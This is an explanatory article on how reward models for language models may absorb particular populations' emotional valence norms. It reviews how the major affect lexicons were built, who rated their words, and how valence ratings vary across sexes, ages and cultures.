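# Whose emotional valence norms do reward models learn?

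## What are a valence norm and a reward model?

A valence norm is the average rating that a group of people gave a word when researchers asked how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Psychologists began collecting these ratings decades before language models existed. A reward model is a neural network that gives each of a language model's replies a single score, and developers use those scores to train the language model. Like a valence norm, the score places text on a scale from worse to better, and some of that text is about feelings. The scores affect how an assistant answers people who tell it about a death, a quarrel or a promotion, so it matters whose sense of what is pleasant and fitting the reward model learned.

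### Valence, arousal and dominance

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a word, feeling or event is. Arousal is how activating or calming it is, and dominance is how much control or power it conveys. "Banquet" has a higher valence than "funeral", "nervous" has a higher arousal than "lazy", and "fight" has a higher dominance than "delicate". These examples come from Mohammad's *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, which introduces an affect lexicon, a list of about 20,000 English words scored from 0 to 1 on each dimension. "Love" and "happy" have the top valence score of 1, while "nightmare" has 0.005. "Abduction" and "exorcism" are among the most arousing words, and "siesta" and "napping" are among the least. "Powerful" and "leadership" score near the top for dominance, and "frail" and "weak" score near the bottom.

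The three dimensions go back to the American psychologist Charles Osgood. In the 1950s, he and his colleagues used a method called the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales between opposites such as good and bad, heavy and light, or strong and weak. They then applied factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated ratings. The three main dimensions were evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (Plisiecki, 2026) maps these onto valence, dominance and arousal, respectively. Osgood's team later found the same dimensions in dozens of cultures, but two populations that share them can still place "pride" or "funeral" at different points on the scale from good to bad.

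The psychologist James Russell began by studying how places affect people's moods. In 1974, he and Albert Mehrabian proposed pleasure, arousal and dominance as a simple description of the emotional impact of environments, as Russell recalled in Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016). *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980) carried the idea over to emotions, arranging emotion words in a circle with pleasure at 0 degrees and arousal at 90. In one of the studies behind it, 36 students at the University of British Columbia sorted 28 words into eight categories and put the categories in order around a circle. "Happy" was at about 8 degrees, "delighted" at 25, "excited" at 49 and "astonished" at 70, so each word in that sequence had more arousal and less pleasure than the one before. Ten of the 36 students produced exactly the order Russell had predicted, which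 is impressive agreement, though the study sampled students at only one Canadian university.

Fear and anger are distinct emotions, but they lie close together on a circle built from pleasure and arousal because both are unpleasant and highly activated. Dominance, which Russell understands as a person's appraised power relative to outside circumstances, helps distinguish them, but in practice it is hard to separate from valence. When Plisiecki placed 27 emotion categories on all three dimensions using word-use statistics from a large body of web text, dominance and valence correlated at 0.96. Anger showed more dominance than fear only after this overlap was removed. Valence is therefore the natural dimension to start with when asking what a reward model has learned, although it leaves out much of what distinguishes one emotion from another.

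Judging that something is unpleasant also differs from feeling bad. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, gives the example of Alice, who meets a bear in the woods and is upset. Her state is her core affect, a blend of pleasure or displeasure with high or low arousal. The bear's capacity to change that state is its affective quality, which people can perceive without being moved. Someone who rates the word "funeral" as unpleasant is doing something closer to perceiving affective quality than to feeling upset. A network can reproduce such judgements whether or not it has any feelings, and in either case we can ask whose judgements they are.

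### Two senses of "norm"

In "valence norm", the word "norm" is a statistical term. Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang used it this way in the title of their 1999 Affective Norms for English Words, for which they averaged many people's ratings on a nine-point scale. Such an average describes how a sample of people rated a word and does not prescribe how anyone should rate it. It can also hide disagreement, since a word's norm is 5 whether every rater gives it a 5 or half give it a 1 and the other half a 9.

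An emotion norm is a shared expectation about which feelings to have or show in a situation. *Adherence to Emotion Norms Is Greater in Individualist Cultures* (Vishkin, Kitayama and colleagues, 2022) describes emotion norms as social norms about how people should feel, which vary between cultures. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild earlier called them "feeling rules". According to *Emotion Regulation and Emotion Work*, these rules set out how strong an emotion should be, how long it should last and what it should be about. In *The Managed Heart*, Hochschild (2012) mentions people who feel relieved or indifferent at a funeral and tell themselves to correct the feeling.

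A population's valence ratings are a poor guide to its emotion norms. At a funeral, many people would feel obliged to hide relief rather than grief, even though relief is pleasant and grief is painful. The University of Amsterdam (2022) summarised research in which people judged it less appropriate to show positive emotions in public than in private, and with distant acquaintances than with people close to them. Two groups might also rate "grief" as equally unpleasant but disagree about whether a mourner should be left to weep, distracted or told to be strong.

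Social psychologists also distinguish prescriptive norms, which concern what people approve of, from descriptive norms, which concern what most people actually do. As Vishkin and colleagues use the idea, a descriptive emotion norm concerns the feelings that members of a culture actually have. Valence norms are averages, but they are not descriptive in this sense. The average rating of "funeral" measures how a sample judged the word, not how often those people feel sad or whether they think they should.

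Suppose a user tells an assistant that her father died last week and that she keeps crying at work. The assistant could try to cheer her up: "He would want you to be happy. You have so many wonderful memories, and every day will feel a little brighter." Or it could acknowledge her grief: "I'm so sorry. Losing your father is a terrible loss, and of course you are crying. Would you like to tell me about him?"

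A program that added up the valence of the words would favour the cheering reply, because it contains "happy", "wonderful" and "brighter", while the other contains "sorry", "losing", "terrible" and "crying". But that total is a poor guide to which reply would console her. One reader may find the cheerful reply kind and the other morbid, while a second reader finds the cheerful one dismissive. These readers disagree about emotion norms, and they could do so even if they agreed on the valence of every word.

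### How developers make a reward model

Developers normally build a reward model from a base model, a language model that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The network then takes a user's message and a reply, and outputs a score for the reply. Everything the base model learned about words, including which words tend to appear near "grief" and "funeral", is still in the network when its training as a reward model begins.

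Developers next need preference data, which are records of which of two replies a rater judged better. The rater may be a person or another AI system. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this usually works with people. The developer writes guidelines about goals such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and paid crowdworkers interpret them while comparing replies. The data therefore reflect at least two sets of judgements, the developer's and the crowdworkers'. For example, a guideline may ask for "supportive" answers without saying whether support means lifting a mourner's mood, so the crowdworker has to decide.

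Training turns these choices into scores by means of the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If *r_A* is the score of reply A and *r_B* the score of reply B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r_A* − *r_B*)))

When the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. The chance is 73% when A's score is one point higher and 88% when it is two points higher.

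Suppose the network at first scores reply A, which stays with the grief, at 0 and reply B, the cheering one, at 1, but the rater chooses A. The formula gave that choice a probability of only 27%. Training minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice, which here is about 1.31. To reduce it, training adjusts the network's weights so that A's score rises relative to B's. Once A is one point ahead, the penalty is about 0.31. Training repeats this over many thousands of pairs. Because the same weights produce every score, a choice about one bereaved user also shifts the scores of replies to other people in distress.

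The formula uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, so adding ten points to both would change nothing. A reward therefore has no neutral point comparable to the middle of a pleasantness scale, and a negative score does not mean that a reply is unpleasant. The formula also uses the rater's choice but not the reason for it. A crowdworker may have picked the second reply for its warmth, for the question at the end, or because the guidelines discourage promises about the future, and the data would look the same in each case. As a result, the reward model learns raters' views about feelings mixed with their views on length, style, accuracy and good manners.

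Developers then use the finished reward model to train a language model. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often Proximal Policy Optimization, changes the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They then train the language model to maximise the average of *r* − β × KL, where *r* is the reward model's score, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's behaviour has moved from the original model's, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

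This step can magnify a modest preference. If 70 of 100 raters choose the reply that stays with the grief, the Bradley-Terry formula fits their choices best with a gap of about 0.85 points between the two replies, regardless of who the other 30 raters are. If the language model was equally likely to write either reply before this step and β is 0.25, then at the mathematical optimum it writes the majority's reply about 97% of the time. Real training does not reach that optimum exactly, and a larger β would weaken the effect. Still, the assistant could end up very rarely using a way of consoling that almost a third of the raters preferred.

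Some developers use a popular alternative, Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Christian and colleagues point out that this method captures preferences equivalent to those a reward model would learn from the same data, so the raters still influence the language model.

### Where valence norms could come in

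This procedure does not require an affect lexicon, and developers do not normally give a reward model one that lists, for example, "love" at 1 and "nightmare" at 0.005. If the model's scores still resemble some population's valence norms, the resemblance must come from the base model, the preference data, or a reward that developers designed around emotion.

The base model is a plausible source of a reward model's valence norm because ordinary text contains a lot of information about valence. Plisiecki took word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from which words occur near one another in web text, and looked for the direction in them that best matched human pleasantness ratings. That direction correlated with the ratings at 0.73. Word vectors are far simpler than a modern language model, and Plisiecki needed the ratings to find the direction, but the vectors themselves were built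 without any ratings. A shared base model could also spread the same pattern to many reward models. Of the ten open reward models that Christian and colleagues examined, four started from Google's Gemma 2 and six from versions of Meta's Llama 3.

Preference data could strengthen such a pattern if raters keep choosing upbeat replies, which would teach the network to score cheerful language highly even when the user is grieving. It could also work against the pattern, since raters who reward patience with sadness would teach the network that a good answer can include words like "terrible" and "crying". Rewards designed around emotion set a norm more directly, because a developer who rewards a model for empathy or for improving a user's mood has to decide how to measure those things, and the measure reflects somebody's view of them.

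If a reward model gives a higher score to the reply that tries to cheer up the bereaved woman, researchers can't tell why from the score alone. The base model may have associated "happy" and "wonderful" with good answers before any rater was involved, or the raters may have wanted mourners to be cheered up. Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by training reward models from different base models on the same preference data, and from the same base model on different preference data, then comparing how each scores the two replies.

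## Who rated the words in the standard affect lexicons?

Researchers can test whether a reward model shares people's sense of what is pleasant by comparing its scores with an affect lexicon. A match is hard to interpret without knowing who rated the words. The ratings in commonly used English lexicons come mostly from university students and paid online workers, many of them in the United States, and one popular list is the work of a single researcher.

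### Ratings from students and crowdworkers

Bradley and Lang's Affective Norms for English Words, or ANEW, has 1,034 words. According to *SentiWords* (2015), the raters were students in groups balanced for gender. They saw each word on its own and rated how they felt when reading it by choosing from the Self-Assessment Manikin, a set of drawings that runs from happy to unhappy. For more than a decade, nearly all research that needed emotional ratings of words used ANEW or a translation of it.

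Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) extended the method to far more words in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*. A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, so "sing" also covers "sang" and "singing". The researchers recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated about 350 words on one dimension, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers asked people to rate how they felt while reading each word and to go with their first reaction. Every list opened with ten words that spanned the range of ANEW scores, from "jail" to "free", so the earlier students' ratings helped set the reference points for the new ones.

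The task paid 75 cents and took about 14 minutes, or 2.4 seconds per word. At that speed, the raters were probably judging each word's affective quality, even though they were asked about their own feelings.

Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018), in *The Glasgow Norms*, collected ratings of 5,553 words from people at the University of Glasgow. Each participant rated every word they saw on nine scales, including a nine-point scale for valence, which Scott and colleagues define as value or worth. They also accounted for ambiguous words, which the other lexicons mostly do not. A rating of "shell" alone, for example, doesn't show whether the rater was thinking of the kind found on a beach or the kind fired from a gun. For 379 ambiguous words, some participants saw the word alone and others saw it with a sense in brackets. The ratings for "shell" alone were closer to those for the seaside sense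 but did not always match them.

### Two lists without a panel of raters

AFINN and the Bing Liu list are sentiment lexicons, designed to detect whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. Neither began with ratings from a panel, but researchers have since used both to test reward models.

Finn Årup Nielsen of the Technical University of Denmark started AFINN in 2009 to measure the mood of tweets about that year's UN climate conference. Nielsen (2011), in *A new ANEW*, states that "the words were scored manually by the author", so there were no instructions to raters. He began with a set of obscene words and a few positive ones, then added words from Twitter, Urban Dictionary and existing word lists. The 2011 version has 2,477 entries, about 65% of them negative, with whole-number scores from −5 to +5. Most positive words have a score of +2 and most negative words −2, so the scores make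 few distinctions among ordinary feelings.

When one person scores every word, nobody else's ratings can offset a mistake. "Futile" and "irresponsible" once scored +2, the usual score for a pleasant word, but both score −2 in *afinn-165*, a later version with 3,382 entries. "Damn" went from −4 to −2, which looks more like a change of mind than a corrected error.

Nielsen was a single researcher in Denmark, but his scores still had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those of ANEW's student panel on the words that the two lists share. The lists put a few words on opposite sides of neutral, including "aggressive", "silly", "alert" and "ennui". The comparison was fairly easy because Nielsen had left out ambiguous words such as "mean" and words such as "surprise" that can be pleasant or unpleasant. Still, a correlation of about 0.8 between a reward model's scores and a lexicon would show only that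 the model had learned the broad order of English words from bad to good, which many different groups of English speakers would also produce.

Nielsen thought ANEW was the better choice for psycholinguistic research because several people had rated its words. A test on 1,000 tweets supports this. On the 299 words that the lists have in common, ANEW's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the tweets' mood, against 0.49 for AFINN's. With the full lists, AFINN did slightly better, at 0.56 against 0.53, probably because it includes slang and swearing.

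The Bing Liu list began as part of a program for summarising product reviews. In *Mining and Summarizing Customer Reviews* (2004), Hu and Liu chose 30 common adjectives, such as "great", "nice", "bad" and "dull", and labelled each positive or negative. Their program then looked up other adjectives in WordNet, an electronic dictionary organised by meaning. It gave an adjective the same label as an already labelled synonym, or the opposite label if it found a labelled antonym. Each newly labelled word could supply labels for others. If a word's synonyms had conflicting labels, the program used the first one it found.

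The list has since grown well beyond those adjectives. The copy in the *sentiments* dataset of tidytext, a text-analysis package, has 6,786 entries, each marked only as positive or negative. They include nouns, verbs and common misspellings, which the 2004 method for adjectives can't account for.

Some of the labels make more sense for shopping than for feelings. The positive half of the list, *positive-words.txt*, includes "cashback", "energy-saving" and "detachable". It also includes "envy" and "envious", perhaps because a camera that other people envy is a good one. Plenty of English speakers would dispute that "chaste" and "deference", also on the list, are positive. If a model rated "envy" as negative, that would not be a sign of an unusual emotional norm.

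### Best-worst scaling and the NRC lexicon

People use rating scales inconsistently. One person's 7 may be another's 9, some people avoid the ends of the scale, and the same person may rate a word differently on another day. To avoid these problems, Mohammad used best-worst scaling for the 2018 NRC VAD Lexicon (NRC is the National Research Council Canada, and VAD stands for valence, arousal and dominance). Raters saw four words at a time and chose the one most associated with happiness, pleasure, positiveness, satisfaction, contentedness or hopefulness, then the one least associated with them.

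Suppose a rater is given the words "banquet", "chair", "lazy" and "funeral", and picks "banquet" as best and "funeral" as worst. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, leaving only "chair" and "lazy" undecided.

A word's score comes from simple counting:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / number of judgements

Each word appeared in eight different sets, and at least six people judged each set, so each word received at least 48 judgements. If a word received 48 judgements and raters chose it as best 30 times and as worst 3 times, its score is (30 − 3) / 48 = 0.56. Scores run from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts them to a scale from 0 to 1, where this word scores 0.78.

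Like an average rating, this score can hide disagreement, since a word that divides raters evenly gets the same 0.5 as one that nobody picks. The score is also purely relative, because raters could not say that all four words were pleasant. If one population found every word a little more pleasant than another did, both would produce the same lexicon. With two words instead of four, the method would be the same kind of paired comparison that produces preference data.

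*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) added about 25,000 words and 10,000 phrases, for a total of 55,001 entries. Raters on Mechanical Turk scored each new term from −3 (very negative feelings) to 3 (very positive feelings), rather than using best-worst scaling. They also had an unusual instruction to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with.

Mohammad hoped this would limit the influence of raters' personal prejudices, but it also changes what the score measures. Someone who loves solitude but believes most people dislike it should rate "solitude" as unpleasant, so their own view never enters the average. Version 2 also combines the new entries with the 2018 ones, so neighbouring words in the file may have scores from different questions, scales and groups of people.

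### Who the raters were

| Lexicon | Judgements per word | Where the raters were | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANEW (1999) | About 50 | Students | Groups balanced for gender | No breakdown |
| Warriner and colleagues (2013) | 18 to 30 for most words | United States | About 60% women | 56% aged 30 or under |
| Glasgow Norms (2018) | About 33 | University of Glasgow community | 72% women | Average 21.7 |
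| NRC VAD (2018) | 48 | "Worldwide", no breakdown by country | 63% men | 70% aged 35 or under |
| NRC VAD v2 (2025), new entries | About 8 | About 95% in the United States | About 53% women | Average 34 |

Each study had many raters. Warriner and colleagues kept data from 1,827 people across the three dimensions, the Glasgow Norms had 829 participants, and 1,020 people answered the valence questions for the 2018 NRC lexicon. But only 12% of Warriner and colleagues' raters were 50 or older, and most had at least some college education. ANEW and the Glasgow Norms drew their raters from universities. People who left school early and people past retirement age therefore contributed few of the ratings in ANEW, the Glasgow Norms, or Warriner and colleagues' lexicon.

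The figures for the 2018 NRC lexicon come from an optional survey that 991 people completed, 55% of those who rated words on any of the three dimensions. The other 45% may have differed from those who responded. Mohammad recruited native English speakers around the world and asked which country they lived in, but the paper gives no breakdown of the answers, so we can't tell whether most of the raters were American.

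It is clearer who rated the words for version 2. The raters were American, apart from a few from India, the United Kingdom and Canada. Mohammad describes the scores as the judgements of American native speakers of English and warns that Mechanical Turk workers do not represent the wider US population. Asking such a group what "most English speakers" would agree with produces largely American guesses about what other English speakers think.

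Men and women rate some words differently, particularly words about sex and violence, so a pool that is 63% men and one that is 72% women aren't interchangeable. Mohammad (2018), in *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*, also offers versions in over 100 languages, which apply the English scores to words translated with Google Translate.

### How researchers removed raters

Crowdworkers earn more per hour if they click at random, so researchers need a way to detect those who do. For both NRC lexicons, Mohammad answered about 2% of the items beforehand and mixed these "gold questions" in with the rest. If a rater agreed with fewer than 80% of the prepared answers, Mohammad excluded them from further work and discarded all their responses.

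This rule excludes people who aren't reading the words, but it can also exclude attentive people who see them differently. Suppose the system checks each rater after ten gold questions. A careful rater whose answers match Mohammad's 95% of the time has about a 1% chance of scoring below 80% and being left out of the lexicon. For a careful rater whose answers match 85% of the time, the chance is about 18%.

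How much this matters depends on the gold questions. Almost no sincere rater will fail a question about whether "love" is more pleasant than "nightmare", but if the questions include words such as "solitude", "obedience" or "pride", the rule could remove people with a different upbringing. Neither paper gives the number of raters removed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Gold questions also showed raters which answers the researcher expected. In 2018, raters learned immediately when they got one wrong, and Mohammad notes that the questions served as examples to guide them. In version 2, only half of the gold questions triggered a pop-up after a mistake. Raters who wanted to keep working had a reason to learn the expected answers, so the prepared answers may have influenced more than 2% of the data.

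Warriner and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the average rather than with prepared answers. When someone's ratings for a whole list ran opposite to the average, they assumed the person had misread the scale, and they reversed the ratings. This affected about 9% of the data across the three dimensions. The assumption is reasonable, because the scale originally ran from 1 for happy to 9 for unhappy, which many people find backwards. Some of these raters had apparently reported that "jail" made them very happy. They then dropped any remaining list whose correlation with the average was below 0.10. Someone who sincerely disagreed about a dozen words out of 350 would rarely fail that test, because so few words barely change the correlation.

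Scott and colleagues filtered responses without regard to the rating given, removing those faster than 0.6 seconds and those from people who did not know the word. Their valence ratings still correlated at 0.95 with ANEW's and 0.93 with Warriner and colleagues'. Filtering by agreement therefore probably changed Warriner and colleagues' averages little for most words, though it could still matter for the few words that people strongly disagree about.

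### What split-half reliability measures

Researchers usually cite split-half reliability as evidence of a lexicon's quality. Mohammad randomly divided the answers for each set of four words into two halves, calculated a lexicon from each half, and correlated the two. For valence, the correlation averaged 0.95 over 100 splits. Warriner and colleagues had reported 0.91, and Mohammad found 0.99 for the new entries in version 2. The last figure may be so high partly because the raters were trying to predict a common answer rather than give their own.

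Average ratings can be highly reliable even when individual raters differ a good deal, because each random half contains roughly the same mixture of opinions. When Mohammad compared pairs of raters who had seen the same four words, their answers on valence matched only about 56% of the time. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since a set often contains two words that are almost equally pleasant.

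If 70% of the people in a pool rate "solitude" at 7 out of 9 and the other 30% rate it at 3, the average is 5.8, and any two large random halves of the pool will both have averages close to that. In a second pool with the proportions reversed, the average is 4.2, and the averages of its halves will be just as close to each other. Each pool could produce a highly reliable lexicon, but the two lexicons would put "solitude" on opposite sides of neutral. Repeatedly splitting the first pool would never reveal the second pool's average, because both halves always contain people from the same places who answered the same question and passed the same filter.

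The range of words also raises reliability. Any two halves will place "love" far above "nightmare", and thousands of easy contrasts like this produce a high correlation even if the halves differ on the words in between. Warriner and colleagues found that raters agreed most about very pleasant and very unpleasant words and least about those near the middle of the scale. A whole lexicon's reliability is therefore a poor guide to how much raters agree on a contested word.

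Comparing two lexicons is a stricter test than comparing two halves of one lexicon's ratings. The valence scores in the 2018 NRC lexicon correlate with those of Warriner and colleagues at 0.81, which Mohammad regards as a marked difference. Random error can't easily explain it. If both lexicons measured the same thing and differed only by chance, their expected correlation would be about 0.93, by a standard formula that takes the square root of the product of their reliabilities, √(0.95 × 0.91).

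One group of raters, mostly women in the United States, rated their feelings on a nine-point scale, while the other, mostly men from unspecified countries, picked words by association from sets of four. Scottish students and American crowdworkers, who both used nine-point scales, agreed at 0.93 on the 4,073 words that their lexicons share. The method and the choice of words, rather than the raters, may therefore explain much of the gap, so we can't tell from the 0.81 how far the two groups of people differed.

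## How much do valence ratings differ between populations?

Most populations that researchers have compared rank words in much the same order from unpleasant to pleasant. The average valence ratings of men and women, of Americans and Spaniards, and even of American and Indonesian students correlate at about 0.8 or higher. Arousal ratings agree much less. But two populations whose valence ratings correlate highly over a whole lexicon can still disagree sharply about a small share of its words, and these may be the ones that matter when someone describes a family quarrel or a loss of faith.

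### Sex, age and education among English speakers

Warriner and colleagues published separate averages for men and women, for raters under 30 and those 30 or over, and for people with and without a college degree. The overall differences in valence were tiny. On the nine-point scale, men's mean rating was 5.13 and women's was 5.00. Younger raters averaged 5.10 and older ones 5.04, and the gap between education groups was the same size as this age gap. Individual ratings of the same word typically had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the gap between men and women, the largest of the three, was only about 8% of a standard deviation.

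Warriner and colleagues found that valence ratings differed between groups at the 1% significance level for fewer than 100 of 13,915 words. Men and women differed more on particular subjects. Men rated weapons, especially firearms and "bow", as more pleasant than women did, and also gave higher ratings to most taboo and sexual words.

That count is a poor guide to how many words men and women really rate differently. About 139 words would pass a 1% threshold by chance even if the sexes agreed on everything. But only about 8 men and 13 women rated the valence of a typical word, so a real difference would need to be about two points to pass. The differences also cluster, which is better evidence that some are real. Among weapon words, men gave the higher rating far more often than chance would predict.

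The small groups also explain why men's and women's valence averages correlated at only 0.79, while the averages for all the American raters correlated at 0.92 with Spanish norms and 0.96 with Finnish ones. An average of eight people's ratings contains a lot of noise. Given a reliability of 0.91 for the full panel, standard formulas predict that the averages of two groups of these sizes would correlate at only about 0.84, even if men and women gave similar ratings in general.

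Valence ratings correlated at 0.83 between education groups, roughly what we would expect if education made no difference to how people rank words by valence. The correlation between younger and older raters was only slightly lower, at 0.82. Men's and women's arousal ratings correlated at 0.52, and the same calculation gives about 0.50 for groups with no real difference. Individual raters disagree so much about how exciting words are that the low correlation is no evidence of a difference between men and women.

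### Agreement within a group

Mohammad instead compared how often pairs of raters agreed within and across demographic groups. On valence, two women agreed 56.55% of the time, two men 56.88%, and a woman and a man 56.41%. Two people over 35 agreed 57.56% of the time, compared with 56.10% for two people aged 35 or under. Two self-described extroverts agreed 58.00% of the time, compared with 56.49% for two introverts. Each comparison used around a million pairs of answers, so even gaps this small can be statistically significant.

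The level of agreement within two groups doesn't show whether their average ratings differ. Suppose every woman in a sample rates "solitude" at 8 and every man rates it at 3. Each group agrees perfectly, but their averages are five points apart. Two badly divided groups can also have the same average. Men agree slightly more among themselves on valence than women do, but we can't infer from this whether men find anything more pleasant than women do.

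Raters agreed across groups about as often as within them. The agreement rate for a man and a woman was within half a percentage point of the rate for two people of the same sex, and raters aged 35 or under agreed slightly more often with older raters than with one another. Most of the disagreement is therefore between individuals rather than between these groups. Because the percentages are averages over all the words, the groups could still differ sharply on a few. Mohammad released the individual answers along with the raters' demographic details, so researchers can look for such words.

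### Comparisons between languages

Valence ratings agree well across European languages. In 2012, French researchers compared twelve sets of norms, seven of them French and the others English, German, Spanish, Italian and Finnish. Correlations between the sets ranged from 0.77 to 0.99 for valence and from 0.28 to 0.82 for arousal. The researchers considered the sets similar enough to merge into a single "metanorm".

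However, their method favoured agreement. They kept a foreign word only if an online dictionary translated it into French and then back into the same word. This left 564 of ANEW's 1,034 words, and the excluded words probably included many whose meanings or emotional connotations differ between languages.

Sianipar, van Groenestijn and Dijkstra (2016), in *Affective Meaning, Concreteness, and Subjective Frequency Norms for Indonesian Words*, extended the comparison beyond Europe with ratings of 1,490 words from 1,402 native speakers of Indonesian, nearly all of them university students, with an average age of 20. Of these words, 637 also had ratings in the American and Spanish versions of ANEW. Indonesian valence ratings correlated at 0.85 with the American ratings and 0.84 with the Spanish, slightly below the 0.91 between the American and Spanish ratings. Noise alone can't easily explain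 the lower figures, because ratings from two halves of the Indonesian panel correlated at between 0.91 and 0.95.

When Sianipar and colleagues separated the sexes, women's correlations between countries ran from 0.77 to 0.92 across valence, arousal and dominance, while men's ran from 0.17 to 0.75. Indonesian men avoided the ends of the scale for arousal and dominance, which the researchers connect with an upbringing that teaches men to restrain their feelings. Using a narrower range would not by itself lower the correlations, so the men must also have ordered the words differently or rated them less consistently. The same amount of inconsistency lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow.

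Two Chinese datasets let us compare populations that share most of their written vocabulary. The final valence ratings in Xu, Li and Chen (2021), *Valence and arousal ratings for 11,310 simplified Chinese words*, came from 1,232 people who had grown up in mainland China. Chan and Tse (2024), in *Decoding the essence of two-character Chinese words*, had students in Hong Kong rate 25,281 words in the traditional script. For the 9,125 words in both datasets, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.87 for valence and 0.62 for arousal.

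| Populations compared | Words in common | Valence | Arousal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Spain | 637 | 0.91 | 0.76 | Sianipar and colleagues |
| United States and Indonesia | 637 | 0.85 | 0.58 | Sianipar and colleagues |
| English and Portuguese speakers | 1,023 | 0.92 | 0.64 | Warriner and colleagues |
| English and Dutch speakers | 3,701 | 0.85 | 0.58 | Warriner and colleagues |
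| Hong Kong and mainland China | 9,125 | 0.87 | 0.62 | Chan and Tse |

Valence ratings from Hong Kong and mainland China correlate about as strongly as ratings from Indonesia and the United States do. These correlations also depend on the choice of words, the number of raters and the wording of the task, so they don't measure cultural distance alone.

Chan and Tse's Hong Kong ratings had a correlation of only 0.38 for valence, and 0.21 for arousal, with an earlier set of ratings of 1,100 words from the mainland. They suggest that differences in instructions and between the two populations may be responsible, but concede that this can't explain why their ratings closely match Xu and colleagues', which also came from the mainland. Ratings of concreteness, or how closely a word is tied to the senses, correlated with the earlier set at just 0.01. People in Hong Kong and on the mainland are very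 unlikely to have unrelated ideas of which words are concrete, so an error in the data or a mismatch in procedure is a more likely explanation than a large difference in how they feel about the words.

### Which words differ most?

Chan and Tse give "city" as an example of a word whose valence might differ between Hong Kong and mainland China. They suggest that people on the mainland associate it with growth and modern infrastructure, while people in Hong Kong also associate it with crowding and a hurried life. They offer this as an illustration, not as a measured difference.

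Xu and colleagues' Chinese ratings of 25 common emotion words, such as "happy" and "afraid", correlated with Warriner and colleagues' English ratings at 0.90 for valence and 0.70 for arousal. They found that the most pleasant and most unpleasant words differed much more between the two languages.

The English words rated most pleasant included "vacation", "happiness", "fun" and "hug". The most pleasant Chinese entry was an idiom meaning that the country prospers and the people are at peace. "Filial piety", "reverence", "success" and a phrase for acting heroically in a just cause were also near the top. Words for murder and sexual crimes were at the unpleasant end of both lists. The English list also included "AIDS", "chemo" and "racism" there, while the Chinese list included "traitor" and an idiom for surrendering sovereignty and humiliating the country.

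Xu and colleagues interpret the contrast as reflecting Chinese collectivism and the lasting effects of China's modern history. That is plausible for the words about the nation, but comparing lists of the most extreme words is a rough way to measure differences. "Filial piety" could rank near the top in Chinese and still be rated only slightly higher than in English. Some of the entries are four-character idioms with no one-word English equivalent, so Warriner and colleagues' list of single words could not have included them.

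Events may also have affected the ratings. Xu and colleagues collected theirs during the COVID-19 pandemic, when "angel in white", a nickname for medical workers, was in the top group. They suggest that years of American debate about interrogation methods may similarly have affected the rating of "torture", which was among the most unpleasant English words in 2012.

The choice of English words also matters. To limit the comparison to words that raters broadly agreed about, Xu and colleagues replaced four English words whose ratings varied widely. This was sensible, but it removed "Christmas", a religious holiday on which Americans themselves differed.

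Comparing the same words in both languages avoids the problem of unmatched lists. For *Perception of Emotion Across Cultures*, a 2025 dataset, 322 native speakers of Mandarin rated the valence, arousal and sensory experience of 4,923 words translated from Warriner and colleagues' English list. Chinese and English speakers differed on both valence and arousal, and the paper attributes this largely to ecological, sociopolitical and religious factors. Ratings alone can't show why two groups differ on a word. To test the religious explanation, for example, researchers would need to know the raters' beliefs and check whether people with similar beliefs gave similar ratings in both countries.

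### What a correlation of 0.9 can hide

Two populations can agree closely overall and still disagree about religion, politics, family and pride. As an invented example, suppose both give the same ratings to eight words: 8.5 for "love", 8 for "sunshine", "holiday" and "friend", 2 for "funeral", "disease" and "nightmare", and 1.5 for "murder". But population A rates "pride" and "protest" at 6 and "prayer" and "obedience" at 4, while population B does the reverse.

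The populations' ratings have a correlation of 0.90 over all twelve words, but −1, the lowest possible value, over the four contested words. Easy contrasts such as "love" and "murder" keep the overall correlation high, as they do with split-half reliability. The populations disagree about whether each contested word is pleasant or unpleasant, but these words have little effect on the overall correlation because their ratings are only one point from neutral.

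In a large lexicon, the gaps can be much wider. Suppose two populations rate 1,000 words, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If they agree perfectly on 978 words but are four points apart on the other 22, and each population rates half of those 22 higher, their correlation is still about 0.9. In a lexicon of 20,000 words, the size of the original NRC one, the same proportion would be about 440 words, enough to cover most of the common vocabulary of worship, government, kinship and honour.

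Like best-worst scaling, a correlation does not capture an overall shift in ratings. If population B rated every word one point higher than population A, the correlation would still be 1. Researchers therefore need to examine contested words separately, using ratings from each population, to find out whose valence norms a reward model matches.

### How valence and arousal go together

Populations can also differ in how closely valence (pleasantness) is tied to arousal (excitement). Yik, Mues and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Valence and Arousal in Samples Across the Globe*, asked 8,590 people in 33 societies how they had felt during a remembered moment. Valence explained 5% of the variance in arousal in Finland but 43% in Beijing.

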